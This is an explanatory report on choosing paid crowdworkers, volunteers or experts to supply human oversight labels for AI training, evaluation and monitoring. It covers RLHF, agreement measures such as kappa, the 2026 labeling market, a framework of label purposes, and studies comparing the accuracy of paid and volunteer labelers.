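# Choosing between paid crowds, volunteers and experts to supply human oversight labels

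## What oversight labels are and who supplies them

An oversight label is a human judgment about the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, used to train, test or monitor the system. A labeler is anyone who supplies such a judgment. AI developers rely on labelers because much of what they want from a system, such as a clear explanation or a sound legal memo, has no automatic test. Developers can hire people by the task, ask volunteers or pay specialists. These groups differ in cost, accuracy and opinions.

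In training, a labeler may read two chatbot answers about treating a mild burn and mark the second as better, which is a preference comparison. In evaluation, a chemist may write the correct product of a reaction into an answer key for scoring models. If nobody can write a key, several people may vote on whether an answer is acceptable. In monitoring, software may flag a conversation in which a user asked how to open a lock, and a reviewer then decides whether the model was right to help or should have refused.

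### From one comparison to every answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that turns preference comparisons into a model's behavior. It has four steps.

1. People compare answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler marks the better one.
2. The developer aggregates the comparisons. Aggregation is the rule that turns several labels for one item into one result, such as a majority vote. Where only one labeler saw each pair, the developer simply pools the pairs.
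3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Fitting adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the labelers' choices as closely as possible.
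4. The developer trains the original model against the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

Labelers do their work in the first step. The reward model then scores huge numbers of answers that no person reads, so a habit in how labelers judge answers can spread to those scores.

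Suppose that one labeler supplies a tenth of all comparisons and always prefers an answer that ends in a summary, while everyone else is indifferent to summaries. When only one answer in a pair has a summary, that answer wins 55% of the time. By the formula above, the reward model then gives a summary about 0.2 extra points. The bonus is small, but any answer can get it, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Unless the penalty or some other part of the score outweighs the bonus, this one labeler's preference may lead the finished model to end nearly all its answers with a summary.

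Something similar seems to have happened with vocabulary. Language models use certain words more often than people do. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that had gone through learning from human feedback, which includes RLHF, with models that had not, and listed 32 words that the first group used considerably more. In an experiment, human evaluators then preferred texts with more of these words. Evaluators' taste therefore probably caused part of the overuse, though this does not trace any word to particular labels. It is also unclear why evaluators like the words. The preference may depend on who the evaluators are, or people who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

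The effects of a mistaken reward can also spread when no labeler is involved. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors involving creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. The case is relevant only to the fourth step, because the fault was in a reward signal rather than in anyone's comparisons.

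### Three groups, and people who fit none of them neatly

Paid crowdworkers are labelers whom buyers hire through online platforms and pay by task or by time, with no expertise required. Volunteers label without pay, out of interest, for a cause, for fun or to use a free service. Buyers choose experts for their proven knowledge of the subject and usually pay them much more than crowdworkers.

Pay and knowledge vary independently, so the groups overlap. A retired botanist who identifies plants for free is a volunteer with an expert's knowledge. A user who clicks a thumb under a chatbot's answer also counts as a volunteer, though few users would think of the click as work. Students who label for course credit get no money, but they may not feel free to refuse. Players of a game can produce labels as a by-product of trying to win. Some studies pay a flat fee for taking part, which gives people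 a reason to turn up but not to hurry through more items. In cases like these, it is more useful to find out what people know and what they get in return than which group they belong to.

Job titles can mislead as well. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science journalist Horgan (2026) reproduced an email inviting him to join a "Generalist Expert" network run by the data company Mercor. Its members write prompts and reference answers and grade models' output on general reasoning. Such a generalist may be an excellent labeler, but is an expert in the sense above only on subjects where someone has checked their knowledge.

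People who choose to take part in labeling tend to differ from those who do not. This self-selection affects paid platforms as much as volunteer projects. An organization that needs the views of a specific population can recruit a representative panel, a group of labelers sampled to match that population.

### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a trusted answer. To measure it during the work, a buyer can mix in gold items, which have known answers, and see how each labeler does on them. A labeler who gets 45 of 50 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 90%, provided the gold items are about as hard as the rest.

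Many items have no trusted answer, at least not when the labeling starts. Buyers then often fall back on agreement, meaning how often labelers give the same label to the same item. Raw agreement flatters labelers, because two people who guess will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

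Take two labelers, Ana and Ben, who each judge the same 100 answers.

| | Ben: acceptable | Ben: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: acceptable | 40 | 10 |
| Ana: unacceptable | 10 | 40 |

If two labelers judge the same 100 answers and agree on 80, their observed agreement is 80%. Say each marks half the answers acceptable. If they had chosen those halves at random, they would be expected to both say "acceptable" on 25% of the answers and both say "unacceptable" on another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

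The correction matters most when one label is rare, as it usually is when people look for harmful output. Suppose Ana and Ben each flag ten answers out of 100 as unacceptable, but never the same one. They still agree on the 80 answers that neither flagged. Chance agreement is now 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is about −0.11. A buyer who saw only the 80% would think this pair as good as the first, although they have no common idea of what is unacceptable.

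High agreement between labelers does not establish that their labels are accurate, because they can share the same misconception, such as one about burns. On questions of value, low agreement may reflect reasonable differences of opinion, which more careful work would not remove.

### The market in late 2026

Amazon Mechanical Turk was for years an important source of labels for machine learning. Amazon launched it in 2005 as a marketplace where businesses and researchers posted small jobs, such as labeling data or transcribing audio, and workers did them for a few cents each. Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but this was not a recent count, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Its workers are also no longer available through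 SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two Amazon services for labeling and human review (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). Anyone who plans from older research on Mechanical Turk workers now has to ask whether the findings hold for workers on another platform.

Amazon's platform had been in decline. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organizer with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said that Amazon had put fewer resources into it while competitors entered the market, and that many workers had moved to those competitors. Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people to train models.

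Buyers also began to want professionals as labelers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings sounded clever but were not reliable enough to be of much use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model improve by trial and error. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such check. AI companies therefore set out to create one, and have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write strict criteria for good work in their fields.

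A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a model's output. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the results. Contractors also grade with rubrics, for example by scoring a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief (Fortune, 2026).

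Most developers find some of these people through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among them. It also lists coders, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists among the people these companies place, at rates that reach $150 an hour and more. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) adds Scale AI and Turing, which also recruit engineers and doctors.

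Investors have put large sums into these companies. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, after which some customers reportedly stopped working with Scale. A labeling company can see what its customers are trying to teach their models, so Meta's competitors had an obvious reason to leave. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that the departures helped Mercor grow. Snorkel AI, another supplier of training data, raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026).

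Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents that The Information's reporters saw for *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

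Gross revenue is everything that customers pay. Mercor passes on about two thirds of it to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). That would be roughly $400 million for labelers in those six months. The rest has to cover the company's other costs.

In November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation of a year before. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote of more than five million experts "in our network getting paid" to train AI models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) puts the number working at any one time at 30,000 contractors, who together receive more than $4 million a day. A buyer should therefore read the five million as the pool from which Mercor can recruit, and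 ask who will do the labeling and where they are based. Of the 30,000 contractors Mercor said it hired in 2025, 80% were based in the United States.

Demand may broaden beyond foundation-model companies, which Mercor expects to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as banks and other large firms pay to test AI agents on their own work. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor gave the 2030 forecast to people it wanted to raise money from, so the figure may be too optimistic.

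### What AI graders have taken over

An AI grader is a model that judges another model's output in place of a person. One example is the reward model in RLHF, which stands in for labelers during training. Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, went further by having a model apply written principles to compare answers for harmlessness, while people still compared answers for helpfulness.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* notes that the platform's closure came as AI systems took over some of the simple data work it had given to people. It is uncertain how much this contributed to the closure, because Amazon gave no specific reason and rival platforms had been drawing workers away.

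Rubrics let a model stand in for an expert on harder tasks. Once a lawyer has written that a brief must cite the controlling case and state the filing deadline, a model can check thousands of briefs against those two criteria without her. The grades still depend on her judgment, which she gives once, in advance. If she forgets a criterion, the model won't check any of the briefs for it, much as one labeler's taste in summaries can spread through a reward model.

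In some cases developers may need no grader. Some researchers think reinforcement learning environments, simulated software where a model practices a task and learns from the result, could replace part of the human feedback, 茄子 reports. In 2026 Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practice in. Mercor also spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on employees' salaries, which don't include contractors' pay. Foody does not say how much of the inference spending goes to grading.

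People still grade answers, too. The invitation to generalists that Horgan published on November 30, 2026 included grading models' output as well as writing prompts and reference answers.

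## Deciding what a label has to establish

When a labeler marks a chatbot's joke as unacceptable but the developer's researchers think it is fine, the researchers can correct the label, reconsider their own view or accept the labeler's decision. The right response depends on what they wanted the label for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three purposes, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers seldom say which one they have in mind, although it affects whom they should recruit and how they should word the task, check the labels and combine them.

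### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The labels are meant only to reproduce what the designers would decide, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

When labels serve as evidence, labelers tell the designers something they don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a phrase insulting. Designers who disagree with such a label have a reason to change their minds. They may still decide that the labeler is wrong, but it would be irrational to ignore the label.

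Labelers with authority decide on behalf of a population. Their labels count because of who they are, whether or not there is a correct answer. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A single worker from an online platform does not have this authority. Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents.

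Authority is the hardest of the three to accept, and Coyne answers objections to it. One is that the word is too grand for people who compare chatbot answers on a screen. By authority, Coyne means only that the labelers' decision gives the developer a reason to act, even if the developer disagrees with it. Another objection is that labelers usually judge whether an answer is harmful or helpful, which looks like reporting rather than deciding. Coyne replies that many tasks are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that labelers in effect settle the question. And a labeler who only says which answer she prefers need not be giving evidence of anything.

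The third objection is that labelers cannot have independent authority over developers, because developers design the task and labelers answer to them. Coyne points out that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself. So the arrangement is possible, but a developer would still have to set it up, for instance by promising in advance to train on whatever the labelers decide as a group. Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly consent to this.

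### Recruiting, wording and combining

The table summarizes what Coyne recommends for each purpose, with example questions adapted from his.

| Purpose | Whom to recruit | Example question | How to check the work | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own answers; agreement | One result, such as the majority's |
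| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | One result, such as the majority's |
| Evidence about a community | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor designers' answers | The share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor designers' answers | Whatever is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

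Majority voting works well for factual questions because the mistakes of independent and reasonably competent labelers tend to cancel out. It is a poor way to report what a community thinks, because if 40% of a representative group find a phrase offensive, a majority label of "not offensive" omits their view. When labels rest on the labelers' authority to decide, the case for majority rule is moral. People who lose one vote may win the next, so they have some reason to accept the result. That reason is weaker for a minority that loses every time, so a developer may want to give its votes more weight.

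Wording can change the labels even when two questions seem equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four simple rules: an office dress code, a school meals policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Some Mechanical Turk workers read a rule and said whether an image or comment broke it. Others, who did not see the rule, said only whether the item had each of the three features the rule prohibited, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers counted any "yes" from this second group as a violation. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people labeled every item in each condition.

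The labels from workers who judged only features implied more violations. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference remained when the researchers told people what the features were for. AI models trained on the feature labels found more violations than human judges did. A company that wants to know whether a reply breaks its policy should therefore show labelers the policy and ask whether the reply breaks it, rather than ask about features and infer the answer from them. The rules were fictional and simple, so the gap on a real policy could be larger or smaller.

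### When agreement is a good check

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had already drawn a similar distinction between labelers who apply one belief written down by the designers and labelers who record their own. To illustrate it, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, which labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not under different instructions. The kappa below is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labelers.

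| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If the purpose is extension, an agreement of 0.78 is a good result, because the researchers wanted people to apply one standard and they mostly did. A low figure would also have been useful, because it would have meant that labelers had misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines had gaps, and designers can fix both. People who had the short definition agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions.

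The first group's kappa of 0.20 is much harder to interpret. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness and some from real differences over what is hateful, and kappa cannot separate the two. Removing the labelers who disagreed most would raise kappa but would also lose the minority opinions that the labels were supposed to record.

Agreement is useful for factual questions because knowledgeable people working independently are more likely to reach the right answer than any particular wrong one, though they can still share a misconception.

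### A dose, a policy and a joke

Suppose a chatbot tells a parent how much fever medicine to give a child of a certain weight. The right dose does not depend on what the developer or the public thinks, so a label on the answer is evidence about a fact. The developer needs pharmacists or doctors, and can test them on gold items from a dosing guide. If two pharmacists disagree, either one of them is wrong or the question leaves out something they need to know. A representative panel or the developer's own researchers would mostly be guessing, so the researchers should not overrule a pharmacist.

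Suppose a bank forbids its chatbot to give financial advice, and the chatbot tells a customer that index funds suit most savers. Whether this breaks the policy is a matter of extension, because the policy is the bank's own. Labelers need to know the policy, and crowdworkers with some training may be enough. The training can be substantial because real policies get long. Röttger and colleagues mention 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021. Whoever owns the policy should write the gold items.

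When trained labelers disagree, a clause is probably unclear. The bank can find that clause more easily if labelers record which one they applied. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), they usually do not.

The joke is more difficult because "too offensive to produce" combines two questions. How many people the joke would offend is a fact about a community, so the developer should ask a representative panel and keep the percentage. But if 30% are offended, someone still has to decide whether that is too many. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about this, and Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for such questions. A company has some right to decide what its own product will produce, and doing so makes clear who is responsible for the result. On questions with a large effect on the public, a decision by a representative group is more legitimate, but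 the developer then has to be willing to accept a decision it dislikes.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose labelers in 2022

Two papers from 2022 give unusually full accounts of who supplied a developer's labels. One, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork, and used four tests to choose them. Candidates flagged sensitive content and ranked answers, and the rough cutoff for each test was 75% agreement with the researchers. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated out of seven, with a rough cutoff of six. Finally, candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

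Nineteen of the labelers answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected labelers who agreed with its researchers, and the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. But Ouyang and colleagues also listed the preferences of the labelers and of the OpenAI customers who had written most of the prompts. Coyne considers the test about cultural groups inconsistent with extension because it selects for knowledge that the researchers may lack. This seems a little harsh, since he accepts elsewhere that designers may simply want labels to follow a community's standards, and designers who want that should recruit people who know the community.

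His complaint about the instructions is more convincing. OpenAI told labelers to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Labelers also put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a person following the instructions could give the same two answers opposite labels at the two stages.

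The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but hired without the screening tests, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening evidently wasn't needed for agreement between labelers. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For extension, however, the important figure is how often labelers agree with the researchers, since two labelers can agree with each other while both depart from what the researchers want. To save money, OpenAI also had only one person label most comparisons, which made it hard to see where labelers would have disagreed.

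At Anthropic, by contrast, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let labelers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They began with US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "Masters" qualification, roughly 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read those workers' conversations with the model and kept the people whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, guessing that they would also judge answers better. These workers and others from Upwork formed a core group of about 30. In a survey, 68% of 28 core workers were white and 71% had a degree, compared with 82% and 64% of 115 workers in a larger, less regular group.

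Anthropic's researchers agreed with these labelers only about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. If random choices would match half the time, that is a kappa of 0.26, and the 72.6% at OpenAI is a kappa of 0.45. Anthropic's figure compares labelers with researchers, OpenAI's compares labelers with each other, and the tasks differed, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

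Agreement of 63% would be a poor result for extension, but Coyne classes the project as evidence. In that case the researchers' labels are not the standard, so disagreement with them does not by itself show that the labelers were wrong. A clearer sign of trouble on matters of fact was that labelers often preferred answers with broken web links, although Anthropic had told them that lying is not helpful.

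Bai and colleagues also had labelers review each other's conversations, and found that agreement was a misleading guide to quality. Choosing between the model's answers was harder in more sophisticated conversations, so labelers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. If Anthropic had selected labelers by agreement, it might have dropped some of the people whose conversations it most wanted.

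The researchers discussed difficult cases with the core group on Slack. Coyne objects that this diluted the labelers' independent judgment with the researchers' own, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice.

### What developers have disclosed since

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to examine the public documents on six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama documents contained high-quality information, and disclosure later shrank or stopped.

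He found nothing further from OpenAI about how it hired or screened workers for GPT-4 or its successors. Anthropic wrote that for Claude 3 and 4 it uses several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. Google mentioned considering diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity in some projects, but did not describe any screening. Meta described language tests and tests on sensitive topics for Llama 2, but these may have applied only to the people who wrote model answers, not to those who made its roughly 1.4 million comparisons. He found no information on hiring for Gemma or Qwen.

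Secrecy between competitors is an obvious explanation. Chalkidis also suggests that the documents now concentrate on reasoning and new capabilities, that the methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed much, and that AI-generated feedback has replaced much of it. Some recent documents do not mention human feedback data. Developers have also become less open in general. Their average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though the addition of new indicators and companies may account for part of the fall.

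This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a developer's choice of labelers. Coyne warns that a company can present its labels as the independent judgment of experts or the public while removing labelers who disagree with its staff. The labelers then seem partly responsible for harmful answers, although the company kept control throughout. To rule this out, a customer or regulator would need to know who the labelers were, what instructions they had, who wrote the gold items and how the developer combined the labels.

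### Splitting a task into separate questions

Coyne's main advice is to break a task into dimensions and choose labelers separately for each. "Helpfulness", for instance, covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. In the answer about fever medicine, a pharmacist could judge the dose while the company decides how formal the reply should be. When a chatbot is asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, the winner is a matter of fact, and Coyne would have a representative group decide only whether the chatbot should answer or decline.

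Anthropic did some of this in 2022, when it collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Dividing the labels further requires more recruiting, more sets of instructions and more computing, and Coyne accepts that at some point the benefit of another division won't justify the extra work and expense.

Another problem is what to do when the dimensions conflict, as when the more accurate answer is also the more offensive. Coyne replies that any single reward score already weights the dimensions against each other, and that developers can ask whether the weights should come from extension, evidence or authority. This makes someone responsible for choosing the weights, though it does not determine what they should be. When a developer only asks which of two answers is better overall, each labeler chooses her own weights, and the developer may never learn what they were.

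## Paid workers and volunteers on questions with a right answer

Some labels have a right answer that someone can check, such as whether a photograph shows a zebra or whether an article mentions a particular drug. On such questions a buyer can compare paid crowdworkers with volunteers by accuracy, without first deciding whose opinion should count. Researchers have made a few direct comparisons, mostly with scientific images and short texts rather than AI output. Volunteers usually matched the paid workers, and in some projects they did far better. But the two groups nearly always differed in more than pay, such as in what they already knew or how researchers recruited them.

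### Finding planets

Planet Hunters is a project on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists go through large amounts of data. Its volunteers search graphs of stars' brightness from the Kepler space telescope for small dips, which may mean that a planet has passed in front of the star. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), Mao, Kamar and colleagues gave this task to workers on Mechanical Turk and compared the results with labels that volunteers had already supplied.

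The researchers chose 250 graphs to which astronomers had added artificial dips, so that they would know the right answers, and mixed them with 750 graphs with no known dips. Each graph covered about 35 days. Workers drew a box around every dip they saw, then went on to another graph or stopped. A box was correct if its center fell inside a dip.

Labelers can mark false dips or miss real ones, so the study measured both precision (the share of a labeler's marks that are real dips) and recall (the share of real dips that the labeler marks). Someone who marks one obvious dip and misses nine faint ones has perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

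The researchers randomly assigned 356 workers to earn 8 cents a minute, 3.31 cents a graph or 1.97 cents a mark. Pay did not depend on accuracy. The rates were meant to pay everyone about $4.80 an hour, but workers paid by the graph were quick and earned $5.58.

| Labelers | Precision | Recall | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | about 50 |
| Workers paid by the minute | 0.713 | 0.497 | 35 |
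| Workers paid by the graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 21 |
| Workers paid by the mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 28 |

For every 100 real dips, volunteers found about 52 and made 27 false marks, while workers paid by the minute found 50 and made 20 false marks. Which group is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a dip than to make a false mark. An astronomer who rechecks every mark may accept more false marks to find two more dips, and someone searching chat logs for rare but dangerous replies may make a similar choice. Workers paid by the graph were the fastest and missed the most dips. Workers paid by the mark made the most marks, and a larger share of their marks were wrong.

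How volunteers compared with paid workers depended on the difficulty of the graph. Mao and colleagues rated difficulty by how large a graph's random noise was compared with the dip. On the easiest graphs, volunteers' precision was significantly lower than that of workers paid by the minute or the graph. On the hardest, it was significantly higher than that of workers paid by the graph or the mark. Workers paid by the minute found the most dips in easy graphs, while volunteers and workers paid by the mark found the most in hard ones. Experience may have helped the volunteers with the hard graphs. The paid workers had only a short tutorial. Many volunteers visited Planet Hunters only once, but others were committed amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own software to analyze the data.

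The volunteers and paid workers used slightly different websites. Planet Hunters asked registered volunteers extra questions, which may be partly why they took about 50 seconds per graph. It also had its own tutorial and a different way of drawing boxes. The project's scientists had found earlier that the drawing method made little difference, but Mao and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a box was correct. The website differences could therefore explain a gap of a few points between volunteers and workers. The comparisons between payment schemes are more reliable, because the paid workers all used the same interface and the researchers assigned them to schemes at random.

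### Spotting changes in wetlands

Volunteers had a much clearer lead in a project by Healthy Gulf, a nonprofit that works to protect the US Gulf coast. Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues analyzed the project's labels for infrared aerial photographs of 387 places in Louisiana in *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science* (2022). Each labeler took a short tutorial on one of six patterns, such as shoreline erosion or signs of oil and gas work, then said whether each photograph showed it.

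835 volunteers and 156 Mechanical Turk workers answered 2,322 questions about photographs from 2016. Each group's majority vote was its label, and a label counted as right if it matched the majority vote of Healthy Gulf's own experts. Volunteers' labels were right for 89.6% of the questions and workers' labels for 70.4%. Answering "no" every time would have been right for 67.1%, so the workers did only 3.3 percentage points better than that, while the volunteers did 22.5 points better.

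The volunteers also cast more votes, averaging 48 per question against the workers' 5. Gandhi and colleagues therefore drew 500 random subsets of the volunteers' votes, each the same size as the workers' total. The volunteers' accuracy fell only to 86.5%, so the extra votes account for about 3 points of the 19-point gap in accuracy.

For a second set of photographs, from 2008, each question had 22 votes from workers and 8 from volunteers. Here the experts judged only the questions on which the two groups disagreed, and they sided with the volunteers 74.6% of the time. But always answering "no" would have matched the experts on 75.9% of these questions, so the volunteers may have done better mainly because they said "no" more often.

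Agreement among volunteers was a good guide to their accuracy. On the 2016 photographs, answers given by at least 90% of volunteers always matched the experts', while those given by only 50–60% matched 61% of the time. An organization can therefore save its experts' time by sending them only the questions on which volunteers disagree. This would have worked badly with the paid workers, who seldom agreed strongly and whose agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that some workers answered without much thought.

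Healthy Gulf collected many more volunteer votes than it needed. Accuracy rose more slowly after five votes per question, and more slowly still after ten. Going from three votes to ten raised accuracy by roughly 10 points on questions of medium difficulty, measured by how much volunteers disagreed, but did little for easy or hard ones. The first few voters usually get easy questions right, and extra voters presumably make the same mistakes on hard ones.

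The researchers also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which gives less weight to labelers who seem unreliable. On the 2016 photographs, it raised the workers' accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered the volunteers' by 6.7, leaving both groups at 82.9%. If both groups had the same number of votes and each used whichever rule worked better for it, the volunteers' lead would shrink from 19 points to less than 4 (86.5% against 82.9%). Much of the workers' deficit therefore probably came from a limited number of careless or confused people, whom a buyer might have screened out. The method is risky, though, because on the 2008 photographs it lowered the workers' accuracy by 2.7 points and the volunteers' by 10.4, and Healthy Gulf could not have known when to use it without experts' answers.

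Gandhi and colleagues analyzed the data after the project had ended and ran no significance tests. Most volunteers labeled the 2016 photographs in the first half of 2021, while the paid workers labeled them in February 2022, and the website's appearance changed over that period.

### Players and quiz takers

People who play a game can supply labels without knowing what the labels are for. Krause and Kizilcec (2015), in *To Play or Not to Play*, compared such players with paid workers on two tasks. In the simple task, people gave a picture a short label. In the harder one, they read a news summary and wrote a question that it answered. Players did the tasks as games on two gaming websites, while workers did them on CrowdFlower at pay rates meant to come to $7 an hour. Both groups got immediate automatic feedback.

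For each task, the researchers randomly chose 50 players and 50 workers who had given at least ten answers. Judges who did not know where an answer came from rated its quality from 0 to 1. On the harder task, players averaged 0.92 and workers 0.78. On the picture task, the difference was not significant. The paper gives two sets of averages for this task, with workers slightly ahead in both (0.96 to 0.92, or 0.98 to 0.96).

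The figures for the harder task are average ratings, although the paper's abstract calls them accuracy, so a score of 0.78 does not mean that 22% of the questions were answered wrongly. Players also could choose topics and skip summaries, while workers got summaries in a fixed order. But players had only 30 seconds per question, while workers had no time limit, could revise poor answers and were paid only if software rated their answers well enough. Gandhi and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Sarkar and Cooper in which volunteers did better than paid workers although both played the same game, so the game format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

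Another system, Quizz, recruited volunteers through online advertisements that invited people to test their knowledge of subjects such as disease symptoms or film directors. Some questions were gold items, which had known answers, and others had no known answer. The system collected new facts from the replies of people who did well on the gold items. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014).

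For comparison, the researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk at 5 cents a question and on oDesk, now called Upwork, at $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups could earn a bonus for a good score. The paid workers still generally did little better than chance, and the best got 68% right over 40 answers. They took about a minute per question, while the unpaid users typically answered within ten seconds, presumably because they already knew the subject.

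Advertising for these volunteers cost an average of 16 cents for each fact that the system could establish with an estimated accuracy of 99%. The cost ranged from 2 cents for disease symptoms to 54 cents for matching artists with songs, since few people know songs from every genre.

### Comments, papers and arguments

Borromeo and Toyama (2016), in *An investigation of unpaid crowdsourcing*, found almost no gap between paid workers and volunteers on one text task and a very large one on another. The first task was to judge whether each of 418 student comments about a mathematics professor was positive, negative or neutral. Measured against existing manual labels, paid workers on CrowdFlower scored 76.08%, and volunteers invited through social media and email scored 76.32%. The workers finished in 3 hours for $15.35, and the volunteers took 45 hours.

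For the second task, people copied the title, authors, year and other details of 70 research papers from the archive of a Japanese university laboratory. Volunteers scored 89.61% and paid workers 27.05%. The volunteers were the laboratory's own members, who could read Japanese and stood to benefit from the finished index. A third of the papers were in Japanese, so the researchers had expected the workers to score at most 67%. Another problem was obvious spam, which made up about 20% of the workers' responses. A buyer can learn little about volunteers in general from this comparison, because only the volunteers could read all the papers.

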